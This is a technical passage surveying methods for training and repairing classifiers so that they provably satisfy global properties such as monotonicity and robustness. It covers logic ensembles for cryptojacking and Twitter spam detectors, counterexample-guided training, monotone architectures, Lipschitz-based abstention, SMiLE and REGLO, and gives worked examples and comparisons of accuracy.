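The score depends only on how the features compare with a finite list of thresholds. For example, pages with 5 and 500 web workers get the same score if all their other features are the same and no threshold for the number of workers lies between 5 and 500. A verifier therefore has finitely many cases to check and needs no relaxation. The ensembles were also small. The cryptojacking detector had four trees with at most 16 leaves each, so at most 64 rules, and the largest detectors had at most 320 rules.

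Verification is still hard in the worst case, because rules, like networks, can encode a 3-SAT formula. The encoding uses features that are 0 or 1 and gives each clause a rule with the value −1 that applies exactly when the clause is false. The ensemble then classifies every input as negative exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Rules also make violations easier to remove. For a given input, the score is a sum of rule values, so a limit on the difference between two scores is a linear inequality in those values. In a neural network, weights in successive layers multiply each other. A requirement such as v·w ≥ 1 allows the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0). The permitted weights therefore don't form a convex set, which would contain the line segment between any two of its points, and this makes the nearest permitted weights much harder to find.

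### Searching for violations with zeros and ones

The verifier uses a 0/1 integer program, which is a linear program whose variables must all be 0 or 1. One variable per condition records whether the condition holds, and one variable per rule records whether the rule applies. If l_k is the variable for rule k and R_k is its value, the score is

F(x) = Σ l_k · R_k.

Further constraints exclude impossible inputs. For example, a page with fewer than 1.5 web workers also has fewer than 4.5, so the variable for the first condition cannot exceed the variable for the second. For whole-number features, conditions such as "x < 0.2" and "x < 0.3" share a variable, because no whole number lies between the thresholds.

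A two-input property needs a second copy of all these variables. For monotonicity in the number of web workers, the copies must agree on every condition about other features. The second page has more workers, so fewer conditions of the form "web workers < η" hold for it. (The paper states the reverse, which would be right for "web workers > η".) The solver then looks for a case where the second page scores lower.

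The other properties need different inequalities. For the high-confidence property at 98%, the first score must be at least ln 49, or about 3.89, and the second must be negative. The small-neighbourhood property needs extra variables that record whether a feature is close to a threshold, because a small change can alter a condition's result only when the feature is close to the threshold.

Any solution describes a counterexample. Apart from rounding, the verifier is both sound and complete.

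### One round on the cryptojacking example

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a detector that has two features, the use of WebAssembly and the number of web workers. The score must not fall as the number of workers rises. The verifier finds that a page with WebAssembly and one worker scores higher than a page with WebAssembly and three. Only a rule with the value R₁ applies to the first page, and only a rule with the value R₂ applies to the second. The part of the algorithm that repairs violations, called the fixer, therefore adds the constraint

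R₁ ≤ R₂.

This removes more than one counterexample, since it covers every pair of pages to which the same two rules apply.

The trainer now makes one pass through the training data, using gradient descent. Hard thresholds are difficult to train this way because moving one very slightly usually changes no example's score, so the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore temporarily replace the rules with a smooth version, called a continuous logic network. A steep sigmoid gives each condition a truth value between 0 and 1, and multiplication replaces "and". If a rule's two conditions have truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule contributes 72% of its value.

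A gradient descent step may break the constraint, so the trainer moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies it. If the step gives R₁ = 1.5 and R₂ = 0.9, the nearest permitted values are R₁ = R₂ = 1.2. With many constraints, finding this point is a quadratic program, which solvers can handle efficiently because the permitted set is convex. The trainer then restores the hard thresholds, and the verifier checks the detector again. In this example, the verifier proves monotonicity, so the loop ends.

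Training can take more than one round. In another example, a detector of Twitter spam accounts must not change an account's score by more than 1 when the share of its tweets containing links changes. The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score changes by 1.31 when this share falls from 0.9 to 0.223. After one round of training, the detector still violates the property on other inputs, so the loop continues.

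Convexity also restricts which properties the method can handle directly. Requiring two inputs to have the same class is not a convex condition, because it allows the score pairs (3, 1) and (−1, −3) but not their midpoint, (1, −1). The high-confidence property is not convex either, so when its verifier finds a counterexample, the fixer requires the score to fall by less than 3.89 between the two inputs, which is a stronger condition but a linear one.

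### Adding trees one at a time

Another part of the algorithm, the booster, supplies the rules using XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of trees by training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. After each new tree, the fixer runs until all the required properties hold again. Constraints from earlier rounds still apply.

Finding counterexamples takes up most of the training time, so Chen and colleagues use several shortcuts. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the fixer can leave the earlier trees unchanged and repair only the new one. They also limit which features some trees can use, which enforces some of what counterexamples would otherwise have to enforce. For the high-confidence property, the first six of ten trees use no low-cost features, so changing those features cannot affect them. The Twitter account detector with five properties has six trees. The first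 uses only features that no property restricts, the next two omit the low-cost features, another two omit the monotone ones, and the last uses all features.

### What the properties cost

The experiments used 4,000 web pages for cryptojacking detection, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 URLs posted on Twitter. Chen and colleagues based some requirements on prices in an underground forum. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names, so they treated name length as a low-cost feature only for names of five or more characters.

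In the table, the true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The detectors without required properties are ordinary XGBoost ensembles.

| Detector | Required properties | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | none | 100% | 0.3% |
| Cryptojacking | any one of four | 100% | 0.3% |
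| Cryptojacking | all four | 100% | 3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | none | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Twitter spam accounts | any one of five | 83.2–86.1% | 2.1–3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | all five | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Twitter spam URLs | none | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Twitter spam URLs | any one of four | 92.9–97.6% | 2.8–5.4% |

The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for Twitter accounts and 3 days for URLs. Training an ordinary XGBoost ensemble takes about a minute.

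For Twitter accounts, enforcing all five properties raises the share of missed spam accounts from 13.0% to 18.4%. For cryptojacking, enforcing all four properties increases false alarms. The detector with these properties flagged 3.2% of the roughly 600 harmless test pages, or about 19 pages, while the ordinary neural network flagged 0.2%, or one page.

Raising the detection threshold might remove many of those false alarms without weakening the guarantees. The detector trained only for stability had every required property except monotonicity, and it flagged only 0.3% of harmless pages. Both detectors ranked pages equally well by a common measure, the probability that a random malicious page scores higher than a random harmless one, which was 0.99831 for each. Raising the threshold is equivalent to subtracting a constant from every score, which would preserve monotonicity, stability and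 the small-neighbourhood property. It would also preserve the high-confidence property, which stability implies when the limit is 0.1 per feature.

The training method also accounts for some of the lost accuracy. XGBoost has a built-in option for training monotone trees, but it can't enforce other properties. The Twitter account detector trained with this option caught 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false positives, while the monotone logic ensemble caught 83.2% with 3.2% false positives. For URLs, XGBoost caught 99.4% with 1.7% false positives, and the logic ensemble caught 96.3% with 3.5% false positives.

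The guarantees also vary in strength. The Twitter detectors' stability limit is 8, so changing one low-cost feature may lower a score from 7.9 to −0.1. The rating would then change from malicious, with a probability of over 99.9%, to harmless. Lowering the limit to 2 reduced the true positive rate from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.9%. The high-confidence property gives more protection, but for the Twitter detectors it covers only attacks that change one low-cost feature, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many accounts reach its 98% threshold.

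### Does the algorithm always stop?

Chen and colleagues state without proof that their algorithm always terminates, which is correct in exact arithmetic. With K rules, 2ᴷ sets of rules might apply to one input, so there are 4ᴷ pairs of sets for two inputs. Each constraint concerns one such pair, and after every round the rule values satisfy all constraints collected so far. A new counterexample to the same property must therefore involve a new pair. The number of pairs is finite even if the thresholds move between rounds, so the loop must end.

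This argument gives no useful limit on the running time, since 64 rules allow about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs. It also assumes that the projection satisfies every constraint exactly. If rounding leaves R₁ slightly above R₂, the verifier may keep finding the same violation.

The algorithm can terminate without finding a classifier, returning "failure" if the constraints contradict one another. Suppose a developer requires a score of at least 1 for pages with ten workers and at most −1 for pages with none, but only one rule applies, and it covers both kinds of page. The rule's value would have to be both at least 1 and at most −1, which is impossible. Adding a threshold between zero and ten workers would resolve the contradiction, so failure does not prove that no suitable classifier exists.

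Chen and colleagues' own five properties can never cause this failure, because a constant classifier with every rule value at zero satisfies all their constraints. The greater danger for these properties is that the constraints accumulate and reduce accuracy. For example, training can reverse a condition, so that a rule for pages with many workers becomes one for pages with few. Monotonicity may then require R₂ ≤ R₁ while the old constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ still applies, which forces the two values to be equal even though the new rules alone do not require it.

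### Counterexamples as training data for neural networks

For neural networks, a common alternative is to add corrected counterexamples to the training data. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called COMET. For each training input, a solver searches for the highest-scoring input whose monotone features have lower or equal values, and the lowest-scoring input whose monotone features have higher or equal values. If the network predicts a quantity, such as a house price, COMET relabels the training input and both counterexamples with the average of their three predictions. If the network predicts a class, the counterexamples get the training input's label.

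The network from the previous section shows why this may never produce a guarantee:

f_w(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + w·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The classifier is monotone in x₂ on the unit square exactly when w ≤ 1. Suppose w = 1.5 and the training input is (1, 0.5), which scores 2.25. The worst violations are at (1, 0), which scores 2.5, and (1, 1), which scores 2. All three inputs get the label 2.25, and the least-squares fit to these labels gives w = 1.3. Another round gives w = 1.18. Each round removes 40% of the remaining excess over 1, so w approaches 1 but never reaches it. As noted earlier, a hard constraint on one well-chosen pair of inputs would be enough to ensure w ≤ 1.

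In experiments by Sivaraman and colleagues, training on counterexamples reduced the number of violations at test inputs by 62% on average, but removed all of them only in some cases. It also improved some predictions. For Boston house prices, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66 when training encouraged predicted prices to fall as the crime rate rose. Accuracy on the two classification tasks hardly changed.

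COMET's guarantee comes from how it makes each prediction. It can return the network's highest score among all inputs with lower or equal values of the monotone features, instead of the score for the input itself. In the example with w = 1.5, it returns 2.5 for (1, 0.5). Raising a monotone feature only adds candidates to this search, so the returned score cannot fall. Each prediction requires a solver, which took a few seconds on the small networks tested. Searching for the worst pair of inputs in advance took 48 minutes for a single feature. The guarantee applies to the network and solver together, so a developer must deploy both to keep it.

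Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, retrain until the network itself passes verification. Their networks have 54 to 100 ReLUs and rate how appropriate eight household tasks are for a robot in a given scene. When the verifier finds a violation, a solver calculates the smallest change to the network's outputs that would correct the violation. The trainer adds the corrected example and similar ones to the data, then trains a new network from random weights.

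The experiments tested two properties. The first is that mopping must be the lowest-rated task if a child is within 0.6 metres. The second, a two-input property, is that mopping near a person must never get a higher rating than mopping near an animal. All 30 runs ended with a verified network, taking 2 to 136 rounds and 43 seconds to 14 hours. Training usually took much longer than verification.

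The two-input property is stricter than it sounds because a scene with both a person and an animal within 0.6 metres belongs to both groups. Any two such scenes must therefore get the same mopping rating, whatever their other features are. The networks may also have learned to give nearly the same ratings to every scene, which could explain their test losses. The mean squared error was between 0.059 and 0.066 before the loop, and all ten runs with the highest learning rate ended at 0.066 or 0.067. Zavatteri and colleagues do not report the error of a constant prediction, which would settle whether the networks learned more than that. In the worst run, the error rose from 0.060 to 0.161.

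### When does the repair of a neural network terminate?

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop might run forever, but argue from learning theory that it terminates with high probability. The theory they cite bounds the number of examples needed to make errors rare. This bound does not show that the loop terminates, because a verifier rejects a network with even one violation.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a stricter loop. In each round, the trainer finds the weights with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the property at all counterexamples found so far. If the loop stops, the final weights also have the lowest loss among those that satisfy the property everywhere, because the trainer chose them from a larger set that includes all of those. If the trainer finds only a local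 minimum, the final result is also only a local minimum.

Whether the loop stops depends partly on which counterexample the verifier returns. For example, suppose a model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative. The loss is |θ|, so the best value that meets this requirement is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the trainer sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. But a verifier that stops at the first violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. The trainer would set θ to each of these values in turn, so θ would stay below 1/2 and the property would never hold.

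Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop terminates for linear models if it uses worst counterexamples and the permitted inputs form a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. This is because the worst violation of a linear requirement is always at a corner, and there are finitely many corners. A similar argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box. For neural networks with unbounded inputs, they constructed a case in which the loop never ends. It is still not known whether the loop always terminates for neural networks with bounded inputs, the most important case in practice. The worst violation can lie anywhere inside the box and move whenever the weights change, so the finite counting argument used for logic ensembles does not apply.

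The theoretical disadvantage of stopping at the first violation did not appear in the experiments. On ACAS Xu and a digit classifier, repair with the worst counterexample often took fewer rounds but was usually slower overall, because finding that counterexample took so long. Repair of the digit classifier was significantly faster when a gradient-based attack ran first and the verifier ran only if the attack found nothing. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations.

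For linear models, the corner argument makes the loop unnecessary, because a developer can impose the requirement at every corner and solve one quadratic program. Boetius and colleagues did this for small linear models used in database indexes, allowing a prediction error of at most 100. The direct method succeeded for 72% of models, while two counterexample-guided tools succeeded for 58% and 30%.

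### Making the network easier to verify

Even if training removes every counterexample, a verifier may be unable to prove the property. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks in control systems, it remains difficult to train easily verified networks with counterexamples alone. The tutorial recommends including the verifier's bounds in the loss and splitting the input space during training, much as ART does. Adding a penalty for counterexamples still helps, and searching for them is more efficient in the smaller regions created by splitting.

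SMiLE, the method of Francobaldi and colleagues, instead changes the network so that each search for a counterexample is easier. It places a large network h between two much simpler ones, which calculate a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for every input. A final linear layer g turns the restricted output into the score:

f(x) = g(max(l(x), min(u(x), h(x)))).

The solver ignores h and lets h's restricted output take any value between the limits. The amount of computation in a search therefore depends on the simple networks and not on the size of h. This is a relaxation, so proofs remain sound, but training may also have to remove spurious counterexamples, which rely on values that h would not output for those inputs.

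For monotonicity, this approximation appears to defeat the purpose of the large network. The search includes pairs of identical inputs, whose scores must be equal, but the solver can assign each copy a different value between the limits. It can therefore rule out a violation only if the limits leave the score no room to vary, in which case h has no influence on it. A robustness property that lets the score change by up to 0.2 between nearby inputs is less restrictive, because the limits can leave a range of up to 0.2 at each input, within which h can still affect the score.

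## Can the property be built into the network, or repaired afterwards?

The methods described so far search for violations and then change the weights. Some network designs make this search unnecessary, because every choice of weights satisfies the property. Developers can train such a network in the ordinary way, but the design limits which functions it can learn.

### Monotonicity from the signs of the weights

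The simplest design allows no negative weights. Raising an input then never lowers a neuron's weighted sum, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so the score cannot fall. If the score has to be monotone only in feature j, only the weights on paths from that feature to the score have to be non-negative. When a feature should lower the score, such as a Twitter account's number of followers, Chen and colleagues multiply it by −1 before it enters the classifier.

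The small network breaks this rule, because x₂ enters its second neuron with weight −1, although the score is monotone in x₂ on the unit square. A different network has the same scores there and obeys the rule for x₂:

2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If the rule must also hold for x₁, no ReLU network can reproduce these scores exactly. The score bends along the line x₁ = x₂, and a neuron that switches there needs an input that rises with one feature and falls with the other.

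A more serious limitation is that ReLU networks with nonnegative weights can compute only convex functions, which bend upwards. Each additional web worker would have to raise a page's score by at least as much as the previous one, so the score could never level off. Such a network also can't require two warning signs at once. Suppose an input should be positive only if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.5. The inputs (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4) are then negative. A convex score at their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), is at most the average of their scores, so this input is wrongly negative too. Nonlinearities that level off, such as the sigmoid, avoid the problem.

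### Integrating a derivative that is never negative

Wehenkel and Louppe's unconstrained monotonic neural network (UMNN) uses the fact that a function never falls if its derivative is never negative. The score is

F(x) = b(other features) + ∫ h(t, other features) dt, with t running from 0 to xⱼ,

where b is any network and h is a network whose output cannot be negative. The weights may have either sign. To reproduce the small network, b returns 2x₁, and h returns 0 while t is below x₁ and 1 afterwards. If h falls towards 0 for large t, the score levels off.

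A computer has to estimate the integral from the values of h at a few points, so each prediction takes several runs of h. The estimate may also fail to be monotone. Suppose h is 1 up to t = 0.3 and 0 beyond. The exact integral is 0.3 for both xⱼ = 0.5 and xⱼ = 0.8. An estimate that uses only the midpoint gives 0.5 · h(0.25) = 0.5 for the first and 0.8 · h(0.4) = 0 for the second. Using more points makes such errors smaller.

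Chen and colleagues compared several monotone classifiers on their two larger data sets. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | False positives | Ranking | Spam URLs caught | False positives | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, not monotone | 86.4% | 2.5% | 0.984 | 98.8% | 2.9% | 0.997 |
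| Linear, nonnegative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% | 0.953 | 93.2% | 18.6% | 0.902 |
| Neural network, nonnegative weights | 78.3% | 2.5% | 0.967 | 98.0% | 6.9% | 0.985 |
| Sum of UMNNs | 86.0% | 3.9% | 0.973 | 98.8% | 2.6% | 0.997 |
| Monotone XGBoost trees | 86.7% | 2.7% | 0.989 | 99.4% | 1.7% | 0.998 |
| Monotone logic ensemble | 83.2% | 3.2% | 0.973 | 96.3% | 3.5% | 0.985 |

Nonnegative weights reduced performance on both data sets, while integration didn't reduce it for URLs and reduced it slightly for accounts. The best results came from XGBoost, which builds monotonicity into its trees by never giving the branch for lower values of a monotone feature the higher score. The logic ensemble, which Chen and colleagues trained on counterexamples, did no better than the UMNNs at ranking accounts and worse at ranking URLs. A built-in design was therefore the better choice for monotonicity alone.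 On the easier cryptojacking data, every monotone classifier except the linear one caught at least 99.7% of malicious pages.

Francobaldi and colleagues cite three designs from 2023 that guarantee monotonicity by constraining weights or activation functions. One way to use such constraints is to limit how steeply a network g can fall. If raising xⱼ by t lowers g by at most K·t, then g(x) + K·xⱼ never falls. For example, the network

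ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

falls at a rate of at most 0.5 as x₂ rises, so adding 0.5·x₂ makes it monotone in x₂.

### An abstention score from a limit on steepness

Leino and colleagues use limits on steepness to guarantee global robustness with abstention, which means that two nearby inputs never get different classes unless at least one of them gets ⊥. For each class i, they calculate a number Kᵢ such that moving any input by a distance d changes the score Fᵢ by at most Kᵢ·d.

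Suppose class j has the highest score at x. If the input moves by at most r, Fⱼ falls by at most Kⱼ·r and a rival score Fᵢ rises by at most Kᵢ·r. Leino and colleagues therefore add a score for abstaining,

F⊥(x) = the largest value of Fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r over all classes i other than j,

and the classifier answers j only if Fⱼ(x) is above F⊥(x). In that case, for every x′ within distance r and every rival i,

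Fᵢ(x′) ≤ Fᵢ(x) + Kᵢ·r ≤ F⊥(x) − Kⱼ·r < Fⱼ(x) − Kⱼ·r ≤ Fⱼ(x′).

Class j therefore still has the highest score at x′.

If r = ε/2, the midpoint of any two inputs a and b that are at most ε apart is within r of both. If the classifier gives a class for a, the original network assigns that class to the midpoint, and the same is true for b. The midpoint has only one class, so a and b cannot get different classes.

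The small network can be written with two scores, f(x) for "positive" and a constant 1 for "negative". If distance means the largest change in any feature, the limits are 2 and 0. For ε = 0.1, the classifier answers "positive" if f(x) > 1.1 and "negative" if f(x) < 0.9. It abstains from 0.9 to 1.1, the same strip calculated earlier.

Adding the separate limits for two scores can overestimate the limit for their difference when the scores move together. For example, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ each have a limit of 2, which add up to 4, but their difference, x₂ − x₁, has a limit of only 2. Leino and colleagues therefore describe a tighter version that limits each difference directly.

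They obtain the limits by finding the most that each layer can stretch a difference between inputs, then multiplying these factors together. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, each of the small network's two layers has a factor of √2, so the product is 2, which is exactly the network's steepest slope. If distance is instead measured as the largest change in any feature, each factor is 2, and the product of 4 is twice the true limit. Leino and colleagues also found the product loose for this second kind of distance, so they used Euclidean distance in their experiments.

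Training uses an ordinary loss with ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct. A network that is steeper than necessary abstains on training examples, which raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, the limit on steepness was 15.8 for a network trained this way, compared with more than ten million for an ordinary network.

The last column of the 2021 results table gives the share of test images for which the network's answer was both correct and certified.

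| Data set | Distance r | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy without abstention | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Photographs (Tiny-ImageNet) | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

Changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps moves a photograph a distance of 36/255. Since r is half of ε, the global guarantee covers pairs of photographs up to 72/255 apart.

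These were the best certified accuracies of any non-probabilistic method at the time, but they are no longer current. This type of certification has since been applied to the far larger models mentioned earlier.

The method's main advantage is fast certification, because the limits are calculated only once, after training. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the fastest competing method. However, each pass through the training data took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for ordinary training.

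Loose limits explain only part of the lost accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network, a search found slopes of up to 11.0, so the true limit lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Leino and colleagues estimate that even an exact limit would raise the certified share from 58% to at most 64%, the share they estimate for a limit of 11.0. They also proved that using one global limit for the whole input space need not reduce accuracy. If separate limits for each neighbourhood can certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier can certify the same inputs with a global limit. The proof constructs this classifier from distances to a boundary halfway between the classes, but ordinary training may not find it.

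### SMiLE

An architecture can also make verification easier without guaranteeing the property. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces ReLUs with a function that acts on groups of neurons. In each layer, it sets the first all-negative group to zero, amplifies the first all-positive group and leaves the others unchanged. Ten neurons in five groups have at most 31 activation patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. The number of patterns still multiplies from layer to layer, and a verifier still has to search them.

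SMiLE (Francobaldi and colleagues, November 2025) combines an easily verified architecture with training that removes violations. As described earlier, it restricts a large network h to the range between two simple networks, l and u, and the solver does not analyze h. The 2025 version handles properties of the form "if the features of two inputs differ by amounts within given limits, then their scores differ by an amount within given limits". This form covers monotonicity, limits on score changes between nearby inputs, and fairness when only a sensitive attribute changes, but not conditions on confidence.

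Training first fits all three networks to the data, with a penalty when l exceeds u, because most of the gradients would then be blocked. The solver then searches for violations under a time limit, which is doubled until the solver finds a violation, the solver proves that none exists, or the limit reaches a maximum. If violations remain at the end, which never happened in the experiments, the solver can still give an upper bound on their size.

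Francobaldi and colleagues also used the handwritten-zero task to test CROWN-IBP, which trains a network using bounds around each training image. It gave correct and provably robust answers for 99.9% of images with pixel changes of up to 0.01, and for 99.0% with changes of up to 0.1. The figures for SMiLE were 97.6% and 90.6%. But CROWN-IBP's guarantees are only local, and each new image needs its own calculation. Classifying and checking 1,000 images took 11.20 seconds with CROWN-IBP and 0.03 seconds with SMiLE, which only has to compare each score with the permitted change. SMiLE also trained faster, taking 7,717 seconds on average compared with 14,138.

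In this experiment, the robustness property lets SMiLE's large convolutional network move the score f(x) away from g(l(x)) by at most the permitted change c, where g is the final layer. Both g and l are linear here, so g(l(x)) is a linear function of the pixels. SMiLE certifies an answer only if the score is more than c from zero, and g(l(x)) then has the same sign as the score. A linear classifier would therefore have given every certified answer as well.

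In their fairness experiments, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much changing only a person's race could alter predictions about reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. They report higher accuracy than CertiFair, a method that adds a fairness penalty to the loss. But they did not test a network that does not receive race as an input, which would satisfy these properties perfectly. Some of the limits were also weak. On the law school data, the loosest limit allowed the score to change by 5, enough to move a predicted probability from 8% to 92%.

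### Repairing the last layer

A developer who obtains a trained network from someone else may not have the data to train a new one. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a repair method for this situation. The method adjusts only the last layer's weights, so that scores change by at most c when the input shifts by a permitted amount.

REGLO first looks for steep regions. If a shift of at most 0.1 changes a score by more than 0.15, the average slope is above 1.5, so the path must cross a region at least that steep. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant wherever the on/off pattern of the units stays the same. REGLO uses a mixed-integer program to find the steepest such region, then excludes it and repeats the search. For shifts of up to a fixed distance, REGLO's threshold is half the slope calculated here, so it also selects some harmless regions.

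REGLO then calculates the smallest change to the last layer that satisfies the limit in all the selected regions. Take the small network with adjustable output weights,

v₁·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + v₂·ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and require that moving each feature by at most 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.15. This holds when neither weight is larger than 0.75 in absolute value, so the smallest repair changes both from 1 to 0.75. The hidden layer stays fixed, which makes the score linear in the adjustable weights and the permitted set convex, as with the rule values in a logic ensemble.

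This repair only multiplies every score by 0.75. If the developer also lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.75, every input keeps its original class, so the network is no harder to fool, as with the scaling discussed earlier. A trivial repair always exists, because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the scores constant.

Fu and colleagues state that repeated repair always produces a ReLU network with the required property, but their proof appears to have a gap. It covers pairs of inputs that start in a repaired region, but not pairs that start before a steep region and end after it. Suppose the score of a one-input network may change by at most 1 when the input moves by at most 1. The score rises by 0.75 in a very narrow region, at a rate of 0.5 for a distance of 0.5 on each side, and is constant elsewhere. Any permitted move that starts in the narrow region changes the score by at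 most 1, so REGLO has nothing to repair there. It also leaves the regions on either side unchanged, because their slopes do not exceed its threshold of 0.5. Yet a move of length 1 centered on the narrow region changes the score by almost 1.25.

In their fairness and traffic-sign experiments, Fu and colleagues repaired 30 randomly chosen regions instead of every steep one. For a network that predicts credit risk, the property required that changing only a person's age alter the output by at most 0.01. Repair lowered the proven bound on this change from 12.5 to 0.29, and accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%. An attack still found a change of 0.028, so the repaired network violated the property. In a separate repair for ages 25 to 54, accuracy fell to 69.3%. About 70% of the people in this data set are good credit risks, so rating everyone a good risk would be about as accurate.

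For a traffic-sign classifier, the limit was 0.5. In three parts of the input space, repair reduced the proven bounds from 232–246 to 2.3–7.6. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 90.9% and 97.4%. The attack found no violations in the repaired networks, but the proven bounds are too high to rule them out. Fu and colleagues do not report margins, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from smaller scores alone.

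Repair still lowered the bounds much more than further training did. In one part of the input space, training the traffic-sign network on counterexamples took 238 seconds and lowered the proven bound only from 232.3 to 229.5. Repair took 916 seconds and lowered it to 7.6. Both took longer than the original training, which lasted 164 seconds.

Fu and colleagues also compared REGLO with Chen and colleagues' method on the three security data sets. The property they tested limits how much scores can change between nearby inputs. They report that REGLO satisfied it every time, taking between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. Chen and colleagues' method took more than two hours on two data sets and did not finish within 24 hours on the third, a set of Twitter accounts. On the Twitter data, the repaired network caught 94.6% of spammers, compared with 87.1% for the unfinished rule-based classifier, but it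 also flagged 9.2% of legitimate accounts instead of 2.3%. Chen and colleagues had adjusted training on this data set to keep false positives near 2%, so the difference does not show that repair makes a better detector.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Properties covered | Extra computation | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights | monotonicity | almost none | signs of the weights |
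| Integrated derivative | monotonicity | several network runs per prediction | the formula, if integration is accurate enough |
| Abstention score | global robustness with abstention | limits on steepness, updated during training | a valid upper limit on steepness |
| SMiLE | limits on score differences | repeated solver runs during training | a final proof by the solver |
| REGLO | limits on score changes | solver runs after training | a separate proof for the repaired network |

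The first three methods need no verifier that searches the input space, but developers still have to check that the program follows the design and to account for rounding. The accuracy figures can't be used to rank all five methods, because the experiments used different data and properties.

Built-in designs can cover more of Chen and colleagues' security properties than these examples suggest. Stability, for instance, limits the effect of each low-cost feature. A network with the score

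F(x) = A(high-cost features) + (c/2)·tanh(B(x))

satisfies it for any networks A and B. Only the second term depends on low-cost features, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so changing these features moves the score by less than c. If c is at most 3.89, the network also has the high-confidence property at 98%. Redundancy needs a separate limited term for each group of low-cost features, with limits small enough that changing all but one group cannot overturn a confident detection. If A and B are monotone in a feature, the total score is too, and limiting their steepness gives the small-neighbourhood property.

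One network can therefore satisfy all five properties without a search for counterexamples. In such a network, though, low-cost features have limited influence everywhere, and features in different groups cannot interact freely. Chen and colleagues did not test such a network, so its accuracy on their data is unknown.
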